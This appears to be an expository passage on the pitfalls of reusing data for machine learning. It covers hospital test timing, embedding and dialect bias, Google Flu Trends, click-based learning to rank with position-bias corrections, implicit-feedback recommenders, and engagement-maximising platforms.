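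In the first experiment, the researchers ignored the test results and looked only at whether each patient had a given test. Having the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, even after they adjusted for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22. The 22 included cholesterol tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

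The second experiment compared models that used a test's result with models that used its timing (the hour, the weekday and the time since the patient's previous test of that kind). For 174 tests, at least one of the two did better than a model that used only age, sex and race. The timing model did better than the result model for 118 of those tests.

The white blood cell count shows how this can happen. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count survived, as did 93.0% of those with an abnormally low one. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried, so the time of a test partly reflects the doctor's judgement. Some of the effect may be biological, because the body's chemistry varies over the day. Agniel and colleagues also deliberately kept their models simple,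 and the time of a test might improve predictions less in a model that included the patient's diagnoses and drugs.

A model can forecast deaths well from such timings and still be of little use to the doctor, because its forecasts partly reflect what the doctor already suspects. Those forecasts would also go wrong if the hospital began drawing everyone's blood at 4 am. Other entries can mislead too. The date beside a diabetes code is the date of diagnosis, which may be years after the disease began, and the choice of billing code may depend on what an insurer will pay for.

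Developers have also long used web pages to teach computers what words mean, though people wrote them for other reasons. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Writers use "nurse" and "hospital" together, so their vectors end up close. If writers also use "nurse" more often with "she" than with "he", the vectors will reflect that too.

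Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured these associations in embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text. Their test takes two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words A and unpleasant words B, and gives any word w the score

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

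where the cosine is close to 1 if two vectors point the same way. They then compared the average score of two groups of words and divided the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores. Flowers came out 1.5 standard deviations more pleasant than insects, which is harmless. But names common among white Americans came out 1.4 standard deviations more pleasant than names common among Black Americans, and men's names were closer than women's to words about careers.

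Some of the associations are accurate. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's association with women correlated at about 0.9 with the share of women in that job. This would help a program estimate how many nurses are women, but it could count against a man applying to be a nurse if the program sorts job applications.

Modern language models learn from far more text, and further training to make their output polite hides some associations without removing them. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared how models responded to texts in African American English and texts with the same meaning in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, more often chose conviction and the death penalty for them. Training on human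 feedback had made the models' explicit descriptions of Black people more positive but had not removed the prejudice against the dialect. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the exact results may not hold for current systems.

### What is missing

A raised white cell count goes unrecorded if no doctor orders the test. Filling the gap with the average for tested patients assumes that untested patients are just as ill, which the Boston data contradict for most tests. Some entries are missing because the questions are awkward to ask. According to *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* (2025), some clinicians feel uncomfortable asking people with HIV about their social circumstances, and many record systems have no standard field for the answers. An empty entry for housing could therefore mean that the patient has no problem, or that nobody asked.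 Other details are missing because the data's original purpose didn't require them. Australia reused annual tax records to look for welfare debts, but those records don't show when in the year a person earned the money.

Developers also remove data. To build a dataset called C4, Google cleaned a copy of the web, in part by discarding every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and sexual terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that this filter removed about 42% of the documents in African American English, compared with about 6% of those in the English associated with white Americans.

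Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) found that underrepresenting a disadvantaged group in training data caused less discrimination than the literature had led them to expect. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, they tested this on seven datasets, including X-rays and records of crime and income. They removed some or all of the group's members from the training data but kept the group in the test data.

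Wrong labels could do much more harm. The researchers took members of the group with a good outcome, such as a repaid loan, and changed some of their training labels to a bad one. This is label bias, an error in the labels that differs systematically between groups. It was especially damaging when other inputs revealed who belonged to the group. This makes sense, because a model can apply the false pattern to a group only if it can identify its members. The result probably depends on how similar the groups are. If a disease looks different on dark skin, a model trained only on images of light skin is unlikely to recognise it there.

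### How people drew the categories

Part of the gap in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and the other sources may come from different definitions of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues labeled a Mount Sinai image positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the other two sets of labels. Radiologists write these reports for a doctor who knows the patient and can weigh a "possible", but the training label has to be yes or no.

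Some diagnoses can be confirmed more firmly than others. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* (2025) contrasts cancer, which a laboratory can confirm from tissue, with schizophrenia, whose diagnosis depends on more variable behavioural and psychological tests. Models can do worse on data with more strictly confirmed diagnoses. In *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* (2023), four standard networks sorted children's X-rays into normal, bacterial and viral. They did well on a popular public dataset, but worse on one from a hospital that also used laboratory and clinical evidence to settle each diagnosis. The largest fall in the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.19. The patients and equipment also differed, so stricter labels may explain only part of the fall.

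No laboratory test can check the labels for some categories, such as race. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) describes how annotation companies have workers assign the people in photographs to races from a fixed list. The workers often disagree, and the company usually settles the matter by majority vote. The finished dataset lists one race per face and doesn't record the disagreement.

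One study had online workers fill in a depression questionnaire, then trained a model to tell the "depressed" from the "healthy" by the colours in their Instagram photos. Clinicians use such questionnaires as one piece of evidence, alongside interviews and medical history, but the study used the score alone as the diagnosis.

### Proxy hopping

Engelmann and Nissenbaum use the term proxy hopping for a chain of inferences in which each serves as evidence for the next. Their example is a 2016 experiment with the accelerometer, the sensor that detects a phone's movement. A model first inferred from the sensor data whether the phone's owner was walking, running or jumping. The inferred activity then served as evidence of the owner's emotions. Each step needed its own labels, and those for the second step came from a questionnaire about how people felt.

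Errors build up along the chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first model identifies the movement correctly 90% of the time, and that the second chooses correctly between two moods 70% of the time when it has the right movement. Both steps succeed in 0.9 × 70% = 63% of cases. If the second model does no better than a coin toss when the movement is wrong, those cases add 0.1 × 50% = 5%, for a total accuracy of 68%. A developer who tests the second model only on correctly labelled movements will report 70%. Four more steps, each 90% accurate like the first, would lower the total to about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

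The arithmetic problem is the smaller worry, because testing the whole chain would reveal it. Engelmann and Nissenbaum object more to the lack of any reason to think the data is relevant to the conclusion. They argue that high accuracy means little if nobody can explain how walking style or photo colours relate to a state of mind.

The hour at which a doctor orders a blood test helps to predict death, even though it does not affect the patient's health. A correlation like this can be useful before anyone has explained it. But Agniel and colleagues could explain this one, so they could also say when it would fail, for example in a hospital with different routines. Nobody can say when a link between photo colours and depression would fail until they know where it comes from.

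### How the source changes later

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of a source that changed. America's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count visits to doctors for flu-like illness, but the figures arrive one or two weeks late. People search for symptoms straight away. Ginsberg and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, tested 50 million common searches against past CDC figures and kept the 45 that fitted best. They estimated the share of visits that were for flu-like illness, p, from the share of searches that matched the 45, q:

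logit(p) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(q)

where logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)). On later weeks that they had held back, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, and Google published them as a public service.

The model first failed within months, when it underestimated a new strain of flu that spread outside the usual season in 2009. Lazer and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, blame how Google chose the searches. Google compared 50 million candidate searches with only 1,152 data points, so many would fit by luck or because they peak in winter for other reasons. The developers had already removed some seasonal searches, such as those about high school basketball. Lazer and colleagues describe the resulting model as "part flu detector, part winter detector".

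After Google revised the model, its estimates were too high instead of too low. From August 2011 they were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks, and in the winter of 2012–13 they reached more than double the CDC's figure. This could happen because the formula was fitted to searches from one period, so any later rise in q raises the estimate of p, whether or not more people are ill.

Lazer and colleagues suggest two reasons for such a rise. Frightening news coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu, and changes to Google's search engine may have prompted more searches. Google began to suggest related searches in 2011. In 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which could prompt them to search for the diagnosis. Google's engineers made these changes to help searchers and sell advertising, and had no reason to consider the flu model. The explanation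 is plausible but unproven, partly because Google never published the 45 searches.

A simple model that used only the CDC's delayed figures and the time of year was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, with an average error of 0.311 percentage points against 0.486. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches contained information that the CDC's figures lacked. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

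Medical data can change for reasons unrelated to the model trained on it. Agniel and colleagues cite a case in which doctors received payments for screening patients for depression, and new depression-related diagnoses rose sharply. A model trained on records from before the rise would learn a different rate of diagnosis from one trained on records from after it. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which overlapped with the first in time but continued for almost a year longer. Changes in the disease or the patients could explain the drop, but so could a lucky split of the first set into training and test images.

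The web is changing partly because of the models trained on it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the instructions that websites give to web crawlers. Within a year, sites that supplied about 5% of the text in the C4 training dataset had barred crawlers completely. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was over 28%. For developers who follow these instructions, a larger share of the text they can collect will come from sites that are not actively maintained.

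The web is filling up with text that language models wrote. This creates a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data it is later trained on. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. Unusual content disappeared first, and the later models produced nonsense. This setup was harsher than real training, because developers keep their older, human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues added the generated text to the original data, and the collapse did not occur.

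### The case for reuse

Purpose-made data are often too expensive to collect, especially for rare events. About 1% of the X-rays from Indiana showed pneumonia, so a hospital there would have to take and label about 100,000 to get 1,000 positive ones. Many diseases are far rarer. Agniel and colleagues could study 272 tests in two thirds of a million people only because the hospitals had already run the tests.

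Reuse can also work very well. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, learned from the Protein Data Bank. More than 50,000 biologists had contributed structures to this archive since 1971, long before such a program was feasible. Engelmann and Nissenbaum present the archive as the opposite of convenient data because experts built it so carefully. It also suited the task because the biologists had measured exactly what AlphaFold had to predict.

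Few sources match their new task so closely, and a source that suits one task may be wrong for another. Cristianini gives the example of a text collection that is good enough for training a spelling corrector but not for learning the meanings of sensitive words, and therefore proposes certificates that state where a dataset came from and which uses it suits. Even when a dataset suits a task, the law may not permit that reuse.

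Developers can correct some faults once they know about them. When Zech and colleagues balanced the training data so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did better on images from Indiana but worse on new images from the two original hospitals. A developer who tested only on held-out images from those two hospitals would have picked the model that did worse in Indiana.

Agniel and colleagues recommend modelling the hospital's routines instead of treating them as noise. For 127 of the 210 tests that patients had taken at least twice, a model that used both the result and the timing did better than one that used either alone. Timing can also hint at a missing result. An insurer's database may show only that a patient had a test, but if the doctor repeated it soon afterwards, the first result was probably abnormal. A model that uses timing may not transfer to another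 hospital, and would need updating as routines change.

Corrections have limits. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared pneumonia cases extracted automatically from hospital records with a carefully checked version of the same data. The simple extraction was close overall, but mistakes in a minority of cases changed the death rate substantially. Stricter selection criteria improved the match but left a smaller and less typical group of patients, with biases of its own that would be hard to estimate.

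## How does a click become a training label?

A search engine's log lists the queries people typed, the results they received and the links they clicked. To train a model on the log, developers need a rule for turning clicks into labels. They can't simply label clicked pages relevant and unclicked pages irrelevant, because people can only click results the engine shows them, and they mostly click those near the top.

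### Recording clicks instead of asking

The search engine LASER, which covered about 30,000 pages from the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University, was already logging clicks in 1996. Its ranking formula, described in *A Machine Learning Architecture for Optimizing Web Search Engines* (Boyan, Freitag and Joachims, 1996), had 18 adjustable numbers, such as the extra weight for a query word in a page's title. To tune these numbers, LASER's designers had to know which results were good, and they relied on clicks so that the interface could stay simple. Users saw a detailed abstract of each page before clicking, so the designers thought the clicked pages were very likely to be relevant.

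The LASER researchers scored each ranking formula by the average position it gave the clicked pages. A formula that ranks a query's two clicked pages first and second scores 1.5 for that query, and lower is better. For four weeks LASER chose at random among three formulas: a simple count of matching words, a standard formula that gives rare words more weight, and a hand-tuned version that also used headings and links. It answered about 1,400 queries, and people clicked something in about half of them. The researchers then re-ranked the pages for each query with all three formulas.

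| Formula behind the results people received | Score of word count | Score of standard formula | Score of hand-tuned formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 6.26 | 46.94 | 28.87 |
| Standard | 54.02 | 6.18 | 13.76 |
| Hand-tuned | 48.52 | 24.61 | 6.04 |
| Average | 36.27 | 25.91 | 16.22 |

Each formula scores well on clicks on its own results and badly on clicks on the other formulas' results, because users tend to see and click what is ranked high, whatever its relevance. This tendency is called position bias. Boyan and colleagues called it "presentation bias" and dealt with it by giving equal weight to the queries that each formula had answered. The averages then put the three formulas in the order the researchers expected. An automatic search for better settings produced a fourth formula that did about as well as the hand-tuned one.

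### From clicks to comparisons

Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, went further and concluded from the same table that a click probably means a page looked better than the others the person had read about, not that it is good in any absolute sense. The three formulas differed a lot in quality, yet people clicked at about the sixth position on average, whichever formula they had been given.

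Suppose someone clicks results 1, 3 and 7. If they read from the top, they passed over result 2 before clicking result 3, so they probably preferred 3 to 2. By the same reasoning, they preferred 7 to 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on result 1 yields no comparison, because there was nothing above it to skip.

Standard learning algorithms could not use such pairs, so Joachims designed one that could, called the Ranking SVM (support vector machine). It gives page d a score w·Φ(q, d) for query q, where Φ is the list of inputs and w the list of weights. For every pair in which the clicks favour page a over page b, it asks that

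w·Φ(q, a) ≥ w·Φ(q, b) + 1 − ξ

where ξ, which can't be negative, measures how far the pair falls short. Training then looks for the weights that minimise ½‖w‖² + C × (sum of all ξ). The first term keeps the weights small, which helps to prevent overfitting, and the constant C determines how much the violated pairs count. Only differences between pages for the same query matter, so nobody has to decide whether any page is relevant.

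Each of these pairs puts a lower-ranked result above a higher-ranked one, so a model could satisfy them all by reversing the old ranking. Joachims therefore added 50 artificial pairs for each clicked page, putting it above randomly chosen candidates. The added pairs kept the learned ranking fairly close to the original rankings.

About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund tried the method in Striver, a search engine that merged the results of Google and four competitors. After training on 260 queries, Joachims compared the learned ranking with Google's by mixing the two into a single list, so that at any point down the list a reader had seen about the same number of results from each. People clicked more of the learned ranking's results on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13. The other 46 queries were ties or had no clicks. The difference is statistically significant,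 but Striver used Google's own positions as inputs and had adapted to one small group with similar interests, which made beating Google much easier than replacing it would be.

### What people look at before they click

The pairs are reliable only to the extent that people read from the top. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tested this assumption with an eye tracker. They recruited 34 Cornell undergraduates and got usable recordings from 29. Each student used Google to answer the same ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. Five judges later received the same results in random order and ranked them by how promising their abstracts looked.

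The students mostly read downwards. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second and first results 82.6% and 73.9% of the time, respectively. They had looked at the result just below the one they clicked only about half the time. They looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more.

That could simply mean that Google put the better page first. To test this, the researchers ran a second phase with 22 new students, 16 of whom gave usable recordings. Six saw Google's normal ranking, five saw it with the top two results swapped, and five saw it in reverse order. None suspected anything. The table counts the cases in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

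| Ranking | Better result, according to the judges | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

With the normal ranking, students chose the first result in 19 of 20 cases when it was the better one, but chose the second in only 2 of 7 cases when that was better. With the swapped ranking, they still chose a better second result in only 7 of 17 cases, which helps to rule out the explanation that Google's first result, when better, is usually better by a wider margin. Joachims and colleagues called this trust bias because they thought students trusted Google to put the best result first. Their longer account, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), treats the effect of position as established but trust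 only as a conjecture about the cause.

Relevance still affected what the students clicked. When the researchers reversed the ranking, the average click moved down from position 2.66 to 4.03. But the students also settled for worse pages. Among clicks in the top five positions, the average clicked result ranked 3.27 in the judges' order, compared with 2.67 for the other two rankings. A page can therefore attract clicks because the results around it are bad, which the researchers called quality bias.

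The rule that a clicked result is better than the skipped results above it avoids some of this trouble, since it counts a click only when the user skipped a higher result. In the first phase, it matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 89.5% agreement between two judges and 50% for guessing. The rule worked about equally well under all three rankings in the second phase. When judges assessed the full pages instead of the abstracts, it matched their preferences 78.2% of the time.

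A competing rule, that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it, did even better at first, with 84.1% accuracy. But it mostly confirms the order that Google had already chosen. According to the paper, the rule would be 62.4% accurate even if users blindly clicked the first link every time. With the reversed ranking, its accuracy fell to 70.0%.

The samples are small. Six students produced all 27 cases with the normal ranking, and the significance tests treat each choice as independent even though every student made several. The participants were also more experienced searchers than most people. The study is good evidence that position affects clicks, but its percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect on another search engine. It also compared clicks with judges' opinions of relevance, so it doesn't show whether people click what they would want on reflection.

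### Correcting clicks for position

Pairs waste a lot of data, including every click on a first result. A different approach keeps all the clicks but gives more weight to those on results that few people notice. It starts from the examination model, which Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, describe as still foundational:

P(click) = P(seen) × P(relevant)

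The chance that someone sees a result depends only on its rank, and the chance that they find it relevant depends only on the query and the page.

Suppose a search engine displays pages A and B 1,000 times each. People look at A's rank 90% of the time and B's rank 15% of the time, and A gets 90 clicks while B gets 30. By raw clicks, A looks three times as relevant as B. But people saw A about 900 times and B only about 150 times. Correcting for this by dividing clicks by views gives an estimated relevance of 90/900 = 0.10 for A and 30/150 = 0.20 for B, which puts B ahead.

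Researchers call the chance of being seen a propensity, and the correction inverse propensity weighting. Each click counts as 1/P(seen), so a click on A counts as 1.11 and a click on B as 6.67. For a page that has appeared at several ranks, the estimate is

relevance = (1/N) × Σₖ Mₖ/pₖ

where N is the total number of displays, Mₖ the number of clicks at rank k and pₖ the chance that people see that rank. If the examination model is right, the page should get Nₖ × pₖ × relevance clicks from its Nₖ displays at rank k. Dividing by pₖ removes the effect of the rank, so the estimate is right on average. To train a model this way, developers multiply each click's contribution to the training error by the same weight.

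Weighting clicks this way makes the estimates noisier. In the example, chance variation in the clicks gives A's estimate a standard error of about 0.01 and B's about 0.036. At a rank that people look at 1% of the time, a single click would count as 100, so developers often set a minimum for pₖ, such as 0.1, so that no click counts more than ten times. This practice, called "clipping", brings back some of the bias. If people see a page 5% of the time and its true relevance is 0.20, it should get 10 clicks from 1,000 displays. With clipping, these count as 100, and the estimate is 0.10.

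### Estimating how often people see each rank

Few search engines can track where their users look, so developers estimate the viewing probabilities from clicks. The most direct way is to shuffle the results at random for a small share of searches. *CaliCausalRank* (2026), a paper on ranking advertisements, proposes shuffling 1% of displays, although its experiments only simulate the position effect. After shuffling, pages at every rank are equally relevant on average, so if people click 8% of results at rank 1 and 2% at rank 5, they see rank 5 a quarter as often as rank 1. Ratios like this are enough for sorting pages, because an error in the overall scale changes every estimate by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

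Because shuffling gives some people worse results, developers can instead look for pages that have already appeared at different ranks for the same query, perhaps because the company was testing two ranking formulas. Since the page and query are the same, a change in the click rate should reflect the change in rank. Developers can also estimate relevance and position effects together. Two-tower models, which Airbnb and YouTube have used, have one part that scores the page's features and another that scores its rank. During training, the model adds the two scores to predict clicks. The search engine then ranks pages using only the first part.

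None of this works if the data cannot separate a page's relevance from the effect of its rank. Suppose one page always appears first and gets clicks 9% of the time, while another always appears second and gets them 3% of the time. The second page might have a relevance of 0.20 at a rank that people see 15% of the time, or 0.05 at a rank that they see 60% of the time. Both explanations predict the same clicks, so more searches with the same ordering would not help. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis respond to this kind of uncertainty by having their model output a range of plausible values for each probability instead of one number. They concede that training could in theory shrink these ranges to single points, so they treat the ranges as a useful approximation.

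Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out when a two-tower model can separate relevance from position. It can if some pages move between ranks in a way that links all the ranks together. If one page has appeared at ranks 1 and 2 and another at ranks 2 and 3, ranks 1 and 3 can be compared too. Even without such moves, similar pages at different ranks are enough, provided that the model gives similar pages similar scores. Similar pages are harder to find as developers add inputs, because fewer pages are then alike on every input.

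The old ranking can also introduce errors when the click model is wrong. Training reduces the average error over the results people were shown, which the old ranking determined. If the model underestimates clicks on a certain kind of page, and the old ranking usually put such pages first, the model can compensate by exaggerating the effect of first place. Hager and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated clicks on the Bing dataset. When they gave the old ranking all 136 inputs and the new model only 100, the estimated position effects were wrong, and the error was larger when the old ranking was less random. When the model matched the simulated users' behaviour and the data could separate the effects of position and page, the old ranking made no difference.

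Giving more weight to displays that the old ranking rarely produced could remove the extra error. The error from the wrong model itself remained, and the weighting had no effect if pages never changed rank.

Trust bias is one way the examination model can be wrong. The Cornell students looked at the first two results about equally often, so weights based on eye tracking would barely have changed the balance of clicks between them. Weights estimated from shuffled results would do better, because they reflect everything that makes people click less at lower ranks. But if people click some irrelevant pages only because they come first, dividing by a viewing probability won't remove those extra clicks.

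### Do the corrections help on real search logs?

Researchers had tested most of these methods on simulated clicks. The simulations usually followed the examination model, so a correction based on that model had a good chance of working. The Chinese search company Baidu then released logs of 1.2 billion real searches, along with expert relevance grades for about 7,000 queries.

Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, trained models on about 1.8 million of these searches. Several methods of estimating position bias gave similar results, all showing a strong preference for the top ranks. Correcting for this bias made the models better at predicting clicks but did not consistently bring their rankings closer to the experts' grades. Any gains were tiny compared with those from changing the inputs or the way of measuring training error. The researchers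 also trained six language models from scratch on a larger sample. The best one used uncorrected clicks and scored 8.48 on DCG, the point total that is divided to give NDCG. The same kind of model with inverse propensity weighting scored 7.45. Even BM25, the old word-matching formula, ranked pages better than all the smaller models trained on clicks in the study.

One possible reason is that searchers and experts disagree about what is relevant, so a model could serve searchers better without matching the experts' grades more closely. The test was also unusually hard, because the experts graded pages from far down the list of candidates, while the clicks covered only the top ten. The researchers thought it unlikely that relevance was still mixed up with position in the data, since the different estimates of position bias agreed.

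Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, point out that the examination model also doesn't account for people stopping once they have what they need, which leaves many relevant results unclicked even after people have looked at them. Among Baidu searches with at least one click, about two thirds had exactly one and only 1.2% had more than two. Yu and colleagues added a second weight for the chance that a list of results gets any click, and compared the methods on 485,342 searches.

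| Training method | NDCG for the top ten results |
|---|---|
| BM25, no training on clicks | 0.4769 |
| Clicks without correction | 0.4948 |
| Inverse propensity weighting by position | 0.4925 |
| Relevance and position estimated together | 0.4952 |
| Position weight plus the new weight | 0.5020 |
| Unclicked results at high ranks treated as probably irrelevant | 0.4085 |

Clicks did beat BM25 here, perhaps because one of the inputs was a relevance score from an already trained language model. Correcting for position alone again made almost no difference, and the richer correction helped by less than 0.01. The worst method treated a probable view without a click as strong evidence against a page, but a good engine fills its top ranks with relevant pages, most of which get no click.

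Correcting for position bias may help more on other engines. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) reports better rankings than earlier corrections on both benchmark and industrial data. Its method uses the part of the old ranking that a first model can't predict as a source of near-random variation in position, and does not estimate viewing probabilities. For Baidu, the evidence indicates that position bias is real but that removing it by the standard methods does little to improve rankings as graded by experts. A live comparison like the one Joachims ran would show which ranking searchers prefer, but outside researchers with only a fixed log can't run one.

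### Learning from purchases and viewing

Shops and streaming services often have even less information than search engines. Their records show what a customer bought or watched, but may not show which other items the customer noticed and passed over. Without that information, the rule about skipped results can't be applied. Someone who never watched a programme may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been out when it was on.

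Training only on the items people chose doesn't solve this, because every label would then be positive, and a model that predicted "yes" for everything would make no errors. In their work on television recommendations, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, instead count unwatched programmes as negative, but with very little confidence.

Let r be the number of times that a user has watched a programme. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that preference is

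c = 1 + αr

where α is a constant that the developer chooses. With α = 40, a programme that someone has never watched gets a confidence of 1, one they have watched once gets 41, and one they have watched five times gets 201. Repeated viewing makes the model more certain that the person likes the programme, without raising the preference above 1. The tutorial *Recommendation Systems for Implicit Feedback Dataset* also gives the paper's second version, c = 1 + α log(1 + r/ε), in which each further viewing adds less than the one before.

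The model itself is a matrix factorisation. Picture a huge table with a row for each user, a column for each programme and a preference in every cell. The model represents each user by a short list of numbers x and each programme by another list y of the same length. It predicts the preference by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, x·y. Training chooses the numbers that minimise

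Σ c × (p − x·y)²

over all the cells, plus a penalty for large numbers. Because the lists are short, the model can't simply memorise the table. It has to give similar lists to users who watch similar things, and so it also predicts fairly high preferences for programmes that a user's lookalikes watched but the user did not.

The confidence weights allow those predictions to remain. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for a programme the user has never watched. The label is 0, so the error adds 1 × 0.6² = 0.36 to the loss. An error of the same size on a programme the user has watched once adds 41 × 0.6² = 14.76. Training therefore reduces errors on watched programmes first and can leave high predictions for the rest. The service bases its recommendations on those high predictions, which are in a sense the model's errors on the negative labels.

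The formula doesn't correct for what people had a chance to see. A programme the service promotes on its front page will get more viewers than an equally good one that it makes hard to find, and the formula counts the extra viewing as evidence of preference.

### When the previous system decided who saw what

A recommender's developers should be better placed than the doctors with the pneumonia data, because a computer chose every recommendation and they can record all the information it used. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo argue that developers often waste this advantage. This happens when the old system used some fact about people to choose what to show them, and the new model trains on the resulting clicks without that fact.

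Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a site's visitors are parents. Parents click on toys 6% of the time and other people 1% of the time, while everyone clicks on books 4% of the time. The old system has an input for whether a visitor is a parent, so it shows toys to parents and books to everyone else. The engineers then drop that input to simplify the system. In the log, toys have a click rate of 6% and books 4%, so the new model recommends toys to everybody. The click rate falls to 3.5%, below the 4% it would have been if the model had recommended books to everybody. In the notation used for the pneumonia patients, the engineers needed P(click | do(toys)), which was 3.5%, but the log gave them P(click | toys), which was 6%.

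If the new system trains only on the previous day's clicks, the mistake disappears once the log no longer contains choices based on the missing fact. In a simulation by Merkov and colleagues, the click rate dropped for one day and then recovered. It did not recover when they ran the old and new systems side by side, as companies do in an A/B test, and trained both on their combined clicks. The system with the extra input kept adding its choices to the shared log, so the simpler system kept learning from them and did worse than it would have on its own. A company running such a test could therefore overestimate the value of the extra input.

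Similar trouble can arise when one team predicts clicks and another, using different inputs, predicts sales after a click. Merkov and colleagues did not measure how much real systems lose in these ways. For A/B tests, they suggest training each system only on clicks on its own recommendations, which leaves each with less data.

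## Does engagement show what people want?

Correcting clicks for position bias gives an estimate of how often people would click an item if they noticed it, but doesn't show whether they were glad they clicked.

The question matters most on social media. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, X has around 42 million daily users, who write about 400 million posts a day but read only a few hundred each. The company wants to keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements, but that goal is too general to settle which post to show next. Platforms therefore predict engagement, which is recorded interaction with content, such as clicks, viewing time, likes and shares. A typical ranking formula is

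score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

where each P is a model's estimate of the chance that this user will do that to this post, and the weights w determine how much each action counts.

### Preferences and weaknesses

This formula serves users well if their behaviour reveals their preferences, an assumption that comes from economics. If someone buys tea when coffee costs the same, an economist infers that they prefer tea. Economists have often trusted such choices more than survey answers, which may not predict what people later do. Designers of recommender systems apply the same reasoning to clicks and viewing time.

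Cristianini's objection that a click may reveal a weakness rather than a preference goes back to *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, a 2018 paper he wrote with Burr and Ladyman. They also discuss misleading headlines, which get the click without giving users what they promised. Technical papers often treat "maximising relevance" and "maximising the click-through rate" as the same goal, but the system can measure only the click-through rate.

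The meaning of a behaviour also depends on the service. Burr and colleagues note that a search engine has done well if the user finds the right link and leaves. On a video site, watching one recommendation may make the user want to watch the next, and the system counts the extra viewing as success.

None of this settles how often clicks and preferences diverge, or whether a company that pursues engagement will make its users worse off.

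### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model to answer the second question. They compare a platform to a host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as the user's real ones. The platform wants only to make users happy, but all it can observe is how long they stay. A visit has two phases:

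- At first the reflective self is interested. Each item is worth v on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the interest continues with probability q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average.
- Then the reflective self has had enough, but each item still tempts the impulsive self with probability p. As long as it does, the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W and brings nothing.

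Adding up the phases gives the average length of a visit, T, and its average net benefit to the user, S:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if S would be negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, more tempting content has these effects:

| Chance that an item tempts (p) | Items per visit (T) | Net benefit (S) |
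|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

As content becomes more tempting, engagement doubles while the benefit to the user disappears, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a platform can change only how tempting its content is, the setting with the highest engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

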